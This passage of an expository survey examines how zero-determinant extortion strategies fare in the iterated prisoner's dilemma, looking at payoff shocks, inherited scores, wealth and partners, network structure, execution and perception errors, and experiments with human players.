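Changing payoffs can also break the relation a ZD strategy enforces within a match. In *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma*, Nakamura and Ueda (2026) proved that when a two-player game alternates between two sets of payoffs, TFT does not always equalise the scores, and sometimes no memory-one ZD strategy can.

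Suppose the temptation payoff is 6 for one player and 4 for the other, and the two values swap places every round. All other payoffs stay at Axelrod's values. An opponent of TFT can repeat this four-round cycle:

| Round | TFT's move | Opponent's move | TFT's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
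| 4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |

The opponent defects when its temptation payoff is high and lets TFT retaliate when TFT's temptation payoff is low, so the opponent gets 10 points per cycle and TFT gets 8. With fixed payoffs, TFT could never fall more than 5 points behind, but here its deficit grows without limit.

A longer memory can restore control. Ueda (2026), in *Feedback autocratic strategies in stochastic games*, analysed players that keep a running total of the score difference. In this example, the player would defect whenever it was behind or level and cooperate whenever it was ahead, which would keep the expected gap within 18 points however long the match lasted. The strategies in Ueda's worked examples equalise scores rather than extort, and neither paper simulates an evolving population.

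A single permanent change in the environment can remove an opponent's reason to cooperate with an extorter. Suppose the mutual-defection payoff rises from 1 to 2 while the χ = 3 extorter keeps the same four probabilities. AllC still earns 1.91 points a round against it, but AllD now earns 2. An opponent that adapts will therefore learn to defect, and the extorter's score will drop from 3.73 to 2. Against TFT, the opponent would still earn 3 by cooperating.

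The more an extorter takes, the smaller the shock it can survive. At χ = 3, full cooperation earns the opponent 0.91 points more than mutual defection did before the shock, but at χ = 10 it earns only 0.31 more. A fall in the mutual-defection payoff would instead strengthen the opponent's reason to cooperate. Shocks can therefore help or hurt an extorter that doesn't adjust, depending on which payoff changes and in which direction.

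Direct tests of how extorters fare in an evolving population after a sudden change in payoffs are hard to find. Iliopoulos and colleagues tested sudden changes in the mutation rate but did not measure extortion. Stewart and Plotkin's simulations changed payoffs gradually. The claim that shocks help extorters by supplying new victims remains largely untested.

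## 2009 to 2026: what offspring inherit besides a strategy

When an extorter's victims disappear, its score and its chance of reproducing fall at once, partly because most models pass on only a strategy. The offspring of a high-scoring extorter start with no more than those of a low-scoring one, however many generations of AllC players their ancestors exploited. If offspring also inherited part of their parent's score, its partners or its place in a network, past exploitation might continue to benefit an extorter's descendants.

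### Inheriting part of a score

Suppose offspring start with a fraction h of their parent's accumulated score. If a lineage earns w(t) points a round in generation t, its fitness is

F(t) = w(t) + hF(t − 1).

When h = 0, this is the standard model. When h = 0.9, points from one generation ago count for 90 percent of their original value, and points from two generations ago count for 81 percent. A lineage that has earned w points per generation for a long time has a fitness of w/(1 − h).

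As an illustration, suppose a lineage of χ = 3 extorters has long earned 41/11 points a round (about 3.73) from AllC players, while a TFT lineage has earned 3. The AllC players then vanish, leaving mostly TFT, and the two lineages now earn 1 and 3. At h = 0.9 their fitness changes as follows:

| Generations since AllC vanished | Extorters | TFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.3 | 30 |
| 1 | 34.5 | 30 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 30 |
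| 3 | 29.9 | 30 |

In general, the extorters' lead after t generations is

(30hᵗ/11 − 2)/(1 − h),

which turns negative once hᵗ drops below 11/15. Inheritance delays the reversal but can't prevent it, because the old lead shrinks in every generation while TFT keeps earning 2 points more.

The same calculation also gives the delay for an AllD lineage that used to earn 5 points a round from AllC, and the delay for extorters that meet only AllC players again after a long time without victims.

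| h | Extorters fall behind TFT in generation | AllD falls behind TFT in generation | Extorters regain the lead in generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 31 | 69 | 132 |

Score inheritance therefore rewards past exploitation in general, and AllD benefits from it for longer than extorters do. It also preserves deficits. At h = 0.99, extorters lose their lead in 31 generations but take 132 to regain it.

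The figure of 31 generations also depends on the extorters' long and profitable past. If they had started level with TFT and spent only ten generations with AllC players, they would fall behind in generation 4.

### Is the delay long enough to take over?

In a Moran process, a generation is N births in a population of N. When scores don't affect reproduction, a single newcomer's descendants need N − 1 generations on average to take over, if they ever do. For the extorters' lead to last that long, h must be at least about 0.93 in a population of five, 0.97 in a population of ten and 0.997 in a population of a hundred. These values are approximate, because a lead speeds up a takeover and a lineage that is already common needs less time to complete one.

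Even with enough time, a single extorter is unlikely to take over. The extorters' fitness is at most 24 percent above TFT's for any value of h, because inheritance multiplies both lineages' past earnings by the same factor. Even if that lead never shrank, one extorter among ten players would take over only about 22 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a neutral newcomer. Five extorters among ten would take over about 75 percent of the time. Inheritance therefore helps extorters most if they became common before their victims died out.

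TFT also loses much of its advantage once extorters are common. A TFT player earns 3 points from another TFT player but only 1 from an extorter, so the last TFT player in the population earns no more than the extorters around it. An inherited lead that lasts until then could complete the takeover, but it wouldn't protect the extorters from their own mutants. A more cooperative mutant born to an extorter inherits the same share of its parent's score as its siblings, and then earns more than they do if the population is larger than χ + 1.

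Evolutionary tournaments that give extorters inherited scores are hard to find, so these figures show only what the rule implies. The closest model predates the theorem on extortion and contains only AllC and AllD players. In *Diversity of reproduction time scale promotes cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma games* (2009), Wu, Rong and Holme placed 10,000 players on a grid and set each player's fitness to *a* times its previous fitness plus (1 − *a*) times its latest payoff. This is the formula above on a different scale. They called *a* "heritability", but every newborn started with a fitness of 1, so a player carried over its own past earnings, not its parent's.

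Cooperation increased with a, but only on the grid, where cooperators can form clusters. In Wu and colleagues' equations for a well-mixed population, defectors won at any value of a. Slow replacement also helped defectors, because those at the edge of a cooperative cluster had time to build up their fitness before competing. At a = 0.9 and a small temptation to defect, cooperation peaked when players faced replacement about once every eight rounds.

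### Accumulated wealth

Past earnings can also affect how much a player earns next. In *How Wealth Accumulation Can Promote Cooperation* (Chadefaux and Helbing, 2010), two players stake a fraction of the poorer one's wealth. If one has 100 and the other has 2, the stake is a fraction of 2. Chadefaux and Helbing placed 10,000 cooperators and defectors on a grid, where each played its four neighbours and then copied whichever had gained most in that round.

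Defectors did well at first, and cooperation almost disappeared. The cooperators who survived were in the middle of cooperative clusters and had grown rich by playing each other. By then most defectors were surrounded by other defectors and had little to stake, so they could take little from a rich cooperator. Cooperators then spread over nearly the whole grid, except under the most extreme payoffs. Larger grids helped cooperation because they were more likely to contain at least one cluster that survived the early losses.

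Lee, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation*, worked out the mathematics for players arranged in a line. Without wealth, cooperators win only if cooperation costs less than half its benefit. When the poorer player's wealth sets the stake, they can win at costs up to about 0.695 of the benefit, at the level of randomness the paper mainly studies.

The outcome depends on which way the boundary between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors moves. Wealth falls from one player to the next across this boundary, and the cooperators advance if each player is richer than the next by a factor of more than 1/(2(1 − c)), which is about 1.56 at c = 0.68. The defectors advance at first, but the boundary slows almost to a stop as the difference in wealth grows. The cooperators just behind it then have time to become much richer than the defectors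 just ahead, and the boundary reverses. More randomness in copying also slows the boundary, so it helps cooperation here.

Chen and Szolnoki (2016), in *Individual wealth-based selection supports cooperation in spatial public goods games*, let players join a group project only if their wealth exceeded a threshold. All three wealth models concern simple cooperators and defectors, not extorters. In the two models with wealth-based stakes, a player that copies another's strategy doesn't receive that player's wealth. Chadefaux and Helbing left open even how well TFT would perform.

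A small calculation suggests that an extorter might eventually gain less per match than each player in a cooperating pair if stakes depend on wealth. The same two players meet in a series of long matches of the donation game, with b = 3 and c = 1. Each player starts with a wealth of 100, and each pair stakes 1 percent of the poorer player's wealth on each match. In the first match, two AllC players gain 2 points each, while an extorter with χ = 10 gains 2.58 from an AllC partner, which gains 0.26. But the wealth of the AllC pair grows by 2 percent a match, while the wealth of the extorter's partner grows by only 0.26 percent, which limits the extorter's stakes. From the sixteenth match on, each player in the AllC pair gains more per match than the extorter does.

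AllD would gain 3 points in its first match, but the victim loses 1 percent of its wealth in each match. From the thirteenth match on, AllD gains less per match than the extorter. Wealth-based stakes could therefore favour extortion over outright defection while still favouring cooperation over both.

### Inheriting partners

In the 2013 simulation, symbionts inherited their parent's host, but hosts did not inherit their parent's symbionts. Many social animals seem to inherit partners less strictly. In *Social inheritance can explain the structure of animal social networks* (2016), Ilany and Akçay showed that a model in which newborns tend to connect to their parent's contacts reproduces important features of the social networks of four wild species.

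Akçay (2018), in *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, added natural selection to this model. In a population of 100 cooperators and defectors, each newborn connected to its parent. It also connected to each of its parent's contacts with one probability, and randomly to everyone else with another. Cooperation lasted only when random connections were rare. The chance of inheriting a contact made little difference over most of its range, but very high values harmed cooperation because they made the network so dense that cooperators no longer met mainly each other.

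The probabilities of connecting could also evolve. In a cooperative population, a new contact was likely to be helpful, so individuals that made more random connections did better. Their descendants connected so widely that defectors could spread, and cooperation collapsed. A fitness penalty for connections could prevent this, though the penalty sometimes cancelled out the benefits of cooperation.

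Akçay did not include extorters, but inheriting partners would create a problem for them. An extorter's child would inherit its parent's victims, but it would also have its parent, another extorter, as a partner. Suppose the χ = 3 extorters in a family share the same four AllC partners and are all connected to one another. With Axelrod's payoffs, one extorter averages 3.73 points a round, two average 3.18 and three average 2.82, which is less than TFT earns among cooperators. If reproduction depends on average scores, the family soon loses its advantage unless it finds new victims.

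### Offspring that settle beside their parents

A player's place in a network determines whom it meets. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, tested extorters on a grid and on a scale-free network, in which a few players have far more partners than the rest. The players were AllC, AllD or extorters in a donation game with b − c = 1, so a larger b also means a larger c and makes cooperation harder to maintain.

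Under one rule, a player died and its neighbours competed to fill the empty place, so offspring settled beside their parents. Under another, a player compared its score with a random neighbour's and tended to copy the neighbour if it had scored higher. Both rules made a strategy spread from one place to the next.

Neither helped extorters. If b was low enough for clusters of cooperators to survive among defectors, extorters died out whatever their extortion factor. If b was higher, cooperators died out, leaving extorters and AllD players with equal scores. AllD had taken more from the cooperators, so it usually held most of the grid by then and was more likely to win the slow, random contest that followed. Extorters that settle beside relatives also have to play each other, which is what defeats extorters in a large well-mixed population.

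Xu, Rong and colleagues (2017), in *Extortion provides alternative routes to the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, found that copying can have a different result. Their players copied only neighbours with higher scores, with a probability proportional to the difference in score. At χ = 1.5, extorters still couldn't keep cooperation from dying out on a grid. But at χ = 5, extorters and cooperators together drove out defectors whenever b was above 1.1.

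When b = 1.4, AllD earns 1.40 from each AllC neighbour, while an extorter earns 1.08 with χ = 1.5 and 1.22 with χ = 5. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, extorters with a larger χ spread quickly enough to surround clusters of cooperators before defectors reached them. A defector outside such a cluster met only extorters and other defectors and earned nothing, while the extorters still collected points from the cooperators inside. Cooperation survived only if χ was above about 2.6. After the defectors had gone, however, a larger χ reduced the number of cooperators.

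On a scale-free network, extorters helped cooperators even at χ = 1.5. An extorter with many cooperative neighbours has a high total score, so those neighbours copy it, and it loses the cooperators it was exploiting. Suppose one cooperator remains, with n extorters as neighbours and no other partners. It earns a small gain from each extorter, while each extorter earns χ times that gain from the cooperator and nothing from other extorters. The cooperator has the higher total if n > χ, and its neighbours may then copy it. This is the 2013 small-population threshold, N > χ + 1, applied to a neighbourhood of N = n + 1 players.

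Extorters have also survived under copying in more complicated networks. In *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*, Shen, Gao and colleagues (2022) placed 2,000 players in overlapping groups of three, using nearly the same copying rule as Xu and colleagues. At b = 2 and c = 1, extorters coexisted with cooperators and defectors, but defectors were the most common. Whether copying eliminates extorters on a network depends on the copying rule, the extortion factor, the pattern of connections and the rival strategies. Unbending strategies, for example, can suppress extorters on networks.

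### Choosing the best reply instead

Szolnoki and Perc also tried a rule under which players did not inherit strategies. A player picked one of the other two strategies at random and worked out what it would earn with that strategy against its current neighbours. It almost never switched to a strategy that would earn less. This rule is called myopic best reply because the player ignores how its neighbours might respond.

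With b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and χ = 1.5, a player with four neighbours of the same kind has these options:

| Four neighbours | Total from AllC | Total from extortion | Total from AllD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 4.00 | 4.36 | 6.00 |
| Extorters | 2.91 | 0 | 0 |
| AllD | −2.00 | 0 | 0 |

A player surrounded by extorters does best by cooperating. It can't switch to cooperation by copying a neighbour, because none of them cooperates, but it can switch under a best-reply rule, which lets players choose strategies that no neighbour uses.

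This lets cooperation return to a region of defectors. Extortion earns the same as AllD there, so a few players switch to it by chance. If two of a player's four neighbours become extorters and the other two still defect, the player would earn 0.45 in total from AllC and nothing from the other strategies, so it switches to AllC. Defectors may later exploit the new cooperators until the region returns to mutual defection, which restarts the cycle.

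Without extorters, cooperators disappeared from the grid once b reached 1.09. With extorters at χ = 1.5, cooperators survived up to b = 2, though extorters outnumbered them at high values of b. Szolnoki and Perc called extortion evolutionarily stable under this rule, meaning that extorters persist in a mixed population. A population of only extorters still breaks down. When they removed AllD, cooperators and extorters formed a checkerboard pattern in which extorters did not play each other.

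In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (2014), the same two researchers added TFT and WSLS. Copying eliminated both extorters and AllC on a grid, whatever the values of b and χ. Under best reply, WSLS took over the grid when b was low, but all five strategies coexisted when b was high. On a scale-free network, all five coexisted at every value of b tested. Extorters were much rarer than in the three-strategy version, and changing χ had little effect.

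Extorters can persist even when players don't calculate a best reply. In *Boosting cooperation by involving extortion in spatial Prisoner's dilemma* (Wu and Rong, 2014), players switched to a random strategy when their score fell below a level they aspired to. Extorters survived at every intermediate aspiration level tested, often in checkerboard patterns with cooperators. Two neighbouring extorters earn nothing from each other, so they tend to fall below that level and switch, whereas an extorter and a cooperator both gain and are more likely to keep their strategies.

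## 2015 to 2023: errors in play

An extorter must never cooperate after mutual defection, and a player who makes mistakes can't keep to that rule. But errors also help them by breaking up the endless mutual defection between two extorters.

### How one mistake spreads

If two WSLS players are cooperating and one defects by accident, that player earns 5 and repeats its defection, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake. A perception error has the same effect, because a player that misreads cooperation as defection acts as if it had earned 0 and switches to defection.

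After an error, two tit-for-tat (TFT) players keep retaliating until another error changes the pattern. In a long match all four outcomes become equally common, so each player averages 2.25 points a round, however rare the errors are.

Mistakes can help two extorters who play each other, because they would otherwise defect forever. If one cooperates by accident, the other may cooperate in response. The next table gives the long-run score when a strategy plays a copy of itself and both players make execution errors. The extorter is the χ = 3 example used throughout.

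| Strategy | No errors | 1% errors | 5% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous TFT (q = 1/3) | 3.00 | 2.97 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| WSLS | 3.00 | 2.95 | 2.78 | 2.60 |
| TFT | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Extorter | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.71 |
| AllD | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.29 |

### What the extorter's own errors do to the split

Without errors, an extorter cooperates in the next round with probability 1 + φL if it has just cooperated and φL if it has just defected. L is the extorter's gain in the round just played minus χ times the opponent's gain, and φ is the strategy's scale constant, which is 1/26 in the χ = 3 example.

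Now let each intended move come out as its opposite with probability ε. An intended probability p becomes an actual probability of ε + (1 − 2ε)p. If c is the share of rounds in which the extorter actually cooperates, then over a long match

c = ε + (1 − 2ε)(c + φL̄),

where L̄ is the average of L. Solving for L̄ gives the relation that the extorter really enforces:

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P) + ε(2c − 1)/((1 − 2ε)φ).

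The last term is negative whenever the extorter cooperates in fewer than half the rounds. With 5 percent errors and φ = 1/26, it equals about 1.44(2c − 1), which is large in a game where mutual cooperation gains each player only 2 points. The term also varies with c, which depends on the opponent, so the two scores no longer have to lie on one straight line.

An error-free AllD opponent shows the damage. The extorter intends to cooperate with probability 1/2 after CD, and errors leave a probability of 1/2 unchanged. After DD it intends to defect but cooperates by mistake 5 percent of the time. Its rate of cooperation therefore satisfies

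c = 0.5c + 0.05(1 − c),

which gives c = 1/11. The extorter scores 10/11, about 0.91 points a round, and AllD scores 15/11, about 1.36. Each mistake is expensive because the extorter, having cooperated once, keeps cooperating with probability 1/2.

Against an error-free AllC opponent, the extorter cooperates in about 61 percent of rounds, so the extra term is positive. The extorter's errors raise its own payoff from 3.73 to 3.78 points a round and lower AllC's from 1.91 to 1.82. They raise AllD's payoff by more than they lower AllC's. Without errors, an opponent gains 0.91 points a round by switching from AllD to AllC. With 5 percent errors, it gains only 0.46, about half as much.

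The derivation makes no assumption about the opponent, so it also holds when the opponent errs. If both players make 5 percent execution errors, the scores are:

| Opponent | Extorter's score | Opponent's score | Scores without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 3.67 | 1.81 | 3.73, 1.91 |
| WSLS | 2.43 | 1.66 | 2.36, 1.45 |
| TFT | 1.62 | 1.48 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Another extorter | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.00, 1.00 |
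| AllD | 1.08 | 1.40 | 1.00, 1.00 |

With errors, extorters earn something from one another, which makes them a little harder to replace. A lone WSLS mutant outscores χ = 3 extorters only in a population of at least six, up from five, and a lone AllC mutant only in one of at least eight. In a large population, both mutants still score higher against extorters than extorters do against each other.

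Errors also make it harder for extorters, or at least this one, to spread by chance among AllD players, which is the first step in one route to cooperation. Without errors, a rare extorter scores the same as the AllD players around it. With 5 percent errors, it earns 1.08 points against AllD players, who earn 1.15 against each other. In a large population, extorters do better than AllD only once they make up more than about 53 percent of the players.

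### Why retuning cannot fully repair extortion

The extorter can adjust its probabilities to allow for its mistakes. One simple way is to increase φ, which makes it react more strongly and shrinks the extra term. But at χ = 3, φ can't exceed 1/13, twice the value in the example, so this can at most halve the term's coefficient.

A more thorough remedy is to enforce a different line,

s_X − κ = χ(s_Y − κ),

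where the baseline κ (kappa) is the score at which the two players are level. Exact extortion has κ = P. That requires the extorter's actual probability of cooperating after mutual defection to be zero, and with execution errors it can't be lower than ε. For a general baseline the required probability is φ(χ − 1)(κ − P), so κ has to be above P.

How far above depends on a second limit. After CD, too, the extorter cooperates with probability at least ε. At χ = 3 and the usual payoffs, the two conditions are

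- 2φ(κ − 1) ≥ ε
- φ(15 − 2κ) ≤ 1 − ε

and together they give κ ≥ 1 + 6.5ε. With 5 percent errors the lowest possible baseline is 1.325. A retuned extorter reaches it with φ = 1/13. It intends to cooperate with probability 10/13 after CC, about 0.6 after DC, and never after CD or DD, where its errors supply all the cooperation that the line requires.

This player again gains exactly three points for each point its opponent gains, but the baseline for both players' gains is now 1.325. Against an error-free AllC opponent, it earns 3.61 and the opponent earns 2.09. Against an error-free AllD opponent, it earns 0.95 and the opponent earns 1.20, so it still loses.

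No further adjustment could close that gap. A player who cooperates by mistake in at least 5 percent of rounds falls at least 0.25 points a round behind an error-free AllD opponent, because the player earns 0 and AllD earns 5 each time the player cooperates. Even an AllD player who errs falls behind one who doesn't. Retuning does restore the opponent's incentive to cooperate, since moving from AllD to AllC now gains it 0.89 points, nearly as much as without errors.

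### When the extorter misreads its opponent

In *Extortion under uncertainty*, Hao, Rong and Zhou (2015) reached the same conclusion for perception errors. In their model, players make the moves they intend, but each receives a private signal of the other's move that is sometimes wrong.

After defecting, an extorter must sometimes cooperate if the opponent cooperated and never if the opponent defected. But it sometimes receives a false signal that the opponent cooperated, so it will sometimes cooperate after mutual defection. It could prevent this only by never cooperating after its own defections, and then it couldn't reward an opponent for returning to cooperation.

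Hao and colleagues proved that exact extortion, which they called dominant extortion, is impossible with perception errors. An extorter can still enforce a linear relation between the two players' scores if the baseline is above P. They called this contingent extortion. The extorter gains χ points for each point the opponent gains, but scores less than the opponent when both are below the baseline. The opponent still earns most by cooperating fully.

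Raising the baseline also lowers the extorter's score against a full cooperator. If the average payoffs stay at 5, 3, 1 and 0, each 0.1 added to the baseline lowers a χ = 3 extorter's score by about 0.04 and raises the cooperator's by about 0.05. The extorter also has to know the error rates to choose the right probabilities, an assumption Hao and colleagues stated.

In the AllD example, misreadings harm the original extorter less than execution errors do. If it misreads 5 percent of its opponent's moves, it earns 0.97 and AllD earns 1.11. After mutual defection, an execution error always makes the extorter cooperate, while mistaking AllD's defection for cooperation makes it cooperate only 7/26 of the time.

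Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, showed that no memory-one strategy outside the ZD family could do better. They searched for every memory-one strategy that fixes a straight-line relation between the players' payoffs despite perception errors, and found only ZD strategies and unconditional ones, which cooperate with the same probability whatever happened before. AllC and AllD are unconditional, but the lines they enforce slope downwards.

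TFT also loses its guarantee of equal scores. Under perception errors, it no longer enforces any line except with some special payoffs. Under execution errors, the formula derived above applies to TFT with χ = 1 and φ = 1/5. Against an error-free AllD player, a TFT player who errs 5 percent of the time falls behind by an average of 0.25 points per round. Without errors, it would fall behind by only 5 points over the whole match.

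### Which extortion factors remain

As errors become more frequent, the smallest extortion factors (χ) are the first that an extorter can no longer enforce. To hold the two players' payoffs close to equality, the extorter must cooperate with probability close to 1 after mutual cooperation and close to 0 after mutual defection, and errors push both probabilities towards the middle. A larger χ leaves more room for errors.

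*Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) derived the exact limits for perception errors. In an endless match with average payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, its formulas give a lowest extortion factor of 1 + 10η/(2 − 7η), where η is the probability that a player misreads the other's move. The corresponding limit for execution errors, from the same conditions as above, is 1 + 5ε/(1 − 4ε).

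| Error rate | Lowest χ, execution errors | Lowest χ, perception errors | Lowest baseline at χ = 3, execution errors | Lowest baseline at χ = 3, perception errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| 5% | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| 10% | 1.83 | 1.77 | 1.65 | 1.44 |
| 20% | 6.00 | 4.33 | none | none |

In both models, every factor above the minimum remains enforceable with a suitable baseline as long as the error rate stays below 25 percent for execution errors or about 29 percent for perception errors. Errors rule out exact generosity, as they do exact extortion, because a player who errs can't always cooperate after mutual cooperation. With 5 percent execution errors, a generous strategy with χ = 2 can have a baseline of at most 2.6 instead of 3.

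Short matches tighten these limits. Mamiya and colleagues calculated the lowest factor for average payoffs of T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5:

| Misreadings | Endless match | Another round 90% likely | 80% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.57 | 5.00 |
| 10% | 1.57 | 1.97 | 2.57 | 13.00 |
| 20% | 3.00 | 3.97 | 5.73 | none |
| 30% | 13.00 | 33.00 | none | none |

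The numbers depend on how the model treats payoffs. *Zero-determinant strategies under observation errors in repeated games* (Mamiya and Ichinose, 2020) bases a player's payoff on the signal it receives, so misreadings also change the average payoffs. A misreading rate of 20 percent shrinks the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection from 1 point to 0.4. No extortion strategy then exists when another round is 90 percent likely, whereas a factor of 3.97 is still possible in the table above, which holds the average payoffs fixed.

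Estimates of the limit have also changed. For one set of payoffs and a 6 percent chance of misreading, Hao and colleagues numerically found a minimum factor of 1.78. The exact formula from 2021 gives about 1.45.

A minimum factor well above 1 is a disadvantage for the extorter, because a larger χ gives the opponent less reason to cooperate. These studies establish which splits a player can enforce, but none simulated an evolving population, so they do not show how often such players would reproduce.

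### A tournament at four error rates

When errors are common, a player has to decide whether a defection was deliberate. In *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hutter (2023) designed strategies for this problem and tested them against the 239 strategies in the Axelrod library. Errors reversed 0, 1, 5 or 10 percent of moves. Each tested strategy played five 400-round matches against every opponent.

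Hutter's main strategy, CooperateISO, starts with a forgiving version of TFT that counts how often the opponent has defected after the player cooperated. It keeps cooperating as long as errors could plausibly explain the count. At a 5 percent error rate, for example, it expects five such defections after the player has cooperated 100 times and tolerates up to nine. An opponent can add a few deliberate defections, but the share that goes unpunished shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer.

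CooperateISO plays a forgiving strategy while it estimates the opponent's four memory-one probabilities. It switches to the best reply to that estimate if the reply is expected to earn clearly more than the forgiving strategy has earned so far.

CooperateISO scored higher than every earlier strategy that Hutter compared it with, at all four error rates. The forgiving strategy alone scored below the best competitors but did better than generous TFT, especially when errors were frequent. The best-reply strategy alone was clearly worse than the combination at low error rates because it often destroyed cooperation. At a 10 percent error rate the difference narrowed, since even the forgiving strategy had trouble maintaining cooperation.

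But CooperateISO does badly against its own copies. Each copy begins by forgiving the other, and because the best reply to a forgiving player is to defect, both switch to defection. They then revise their estimates and keep defecting, since that is also the best reply to a defector. This hardly lowers the strategy's score in a tournament where a single copy plays 239 other strategies. In an evolving population it would matter more as the strategy spread, as it does for extorters.

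Hutter therefore proposed three further standards. A strategy should cooperate with copies of itself despite errors, give opponents a reason to cooperate, and find the best reply to simple opponents.

| Strategy | Cooperates with copies | Gives opponents a reason to cooperate | Finds best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | No | Yes | No |
| Generous TFT | Yes | Yes | No |
| WSLS | Yes | No | No |
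| CooperateISO | No | No | Yes |
| CooperateISORevert2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, except to extorters |

CooperateISORevert2 adds two rules for returning to the forgiving strategy. The first applies when the best-reply phase has earned significantly less than the forgiving phase, and it repairs play between copies of CooperateISORevert2. The second applies when the opponent averages significantly more than 3 points a round. The rules slightly lowered its tournament score, but it still scored higher than the best earlier strategy at every error rate.

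The exception for extorters is unavoidable because a strategy that always finds the best reply rewards extortion. An extorter also cannot meet the standard for play between copies.

Hutter did not report how the extorters in the library fared at each error rate. The study offers evidence that, when errors occur in a varied field, strategies do better if they forgive a few unexplained defections but remain ready to stop forgiving.

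## 2014 to 2024: opponents that refuse to give in

Press and Dyson's extorter does best against an opponent who keeps any change in strategy that raises its own score, whatever the extorter earns. When researchers had people play against extorters, many of them refused to cooperate, even though refusing cost them money.

### Sixty rounds against a hidden program

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 biology students play 60 rounds each, with Axelrod's payoffs converted at ten euro cents a point. Every student faced a program with a fixed strategy. The students did not know this, or how long the game would last.

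Two of the four programs were extortionate and two were generous, with factors of 1.5 (mild) and 3 (strong). The strong extorter enforced the same χ = 3 relation as the example in earlier sections, but with φ at its maximum of 1/13. It cooperated with probability 9/13 after mutual cooperation, with probability 7/13 after it had defected and the student had cooperated, and never after the student had defected.

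| Program | Score if the student always cooperates | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3.73 | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion | 3.31 | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| Strong generosity | 3.00 | 2.37 |

The extortionate programs outscored their opponents, as the theorem predicts, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more. Students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68 percent with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

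Switching from constant defection to constant cooperation gains a student 0.91 points a round against the strong extorter and 0.77 against the strong generous program, so money doesn't explain why students cooperated less with the extorter. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the results for these two programs in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. Students began by cooperating about 31 percent of the time with either program. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85 percent of the time with the generous program and 33 percent with the extorter. A simulated learner whose only goal was to raise its own score learned to cooperate with both. One that aimed to raise the two players' combined score and narrow any large gap between their scores behaved more like the students.

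Refusing to cooperate punished the extorter but also lost the student points. A student who cooperated in 10 percent fewer rounds with the strong extorter lost 0.11 points a round, and the program lost 0.29. The ratio of about 2.6 is typical of experiments in which people pay to punish others. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. In a Max Planck Society press release, *Extortioners are only temporarily successful, game theory experiment demonstrates* (2014), Milinski said that many had developed "real feelings of hatred" towards the unknown opponent.

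But the students could have responded this way without noticing the extortion. Across all four programs, they cooperated 81 percent of the time after the program cooperated and 22 percent of the time otherwise. In a long match, a player who followed only those two rates would cooperate in about 37 percent of rounds with the extorters and 63 percent with the generous programs. Ordinary reciprocity could therefore account for most of the gap, although these average rates don't show how any one student played.

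### When people know it is a computer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran a larger version with 256 students and the two strong programs (*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, 2016). They told half of the students that their opponent was a fixed computer program, and varied the length of the game.

| Minimum length | Students knew it was a program | Students did not know |
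|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No significant difference in score | Generous program scored higher |
| 500 rounds | Extortionate program scored higher | Generous program scored higher |

In the long games with informed students, the extorter averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26, although students cooperated with both at about the same rate (68 and 65 percent). In the last 60 rounds, the extorter averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

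Extra time helped the extorter only when students knew what they were facing. Informed students cooperated with it 56 percent of the time in the first 100 rounds and 76 percent in the last 100. Uninformed students cooperated with it less and less over the 500 rounds, so a lack of time to learn can't be the only reason for the refusals in 2014.

The experiment can't separate two plausible reasons why knowing about the program mattered. Wang and colleagues suggested that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. Informed students also knew the program was fixed, so they had no hope of winning better terms by holding out. Testing people against a human who visibly could not change strategy would help distinguish these explanations.

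### A bonus for finishing ahead

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) paired 102 students with one another for 49 rounds. Some pairs played only for their scores. In others, a player could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10 percent more than the partner. In some of these pairs only one named player could win the bonus, and in the rest either player could.

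| | No bonus | Bonus open to one player | Bonus open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a player cooperated | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average score per round | 2.31 | 1.89 | 1.90 |

When only one player could win the bonus, an average player earned about €9.26 from all 49 rounds, which was less than the bonus. Ten of the 18 named players finished far enough ahead to collect it.

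Partners of the extortion-like players often defected in protest, but the extortion-like players responded to cooperation no more generously in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. They earned less from the game than players in the generous pairs without a bonus, and came out ahead only with the €10 bonus. The bonus made outscoring a partner valuable in itself, as it is in an evolving population of two.

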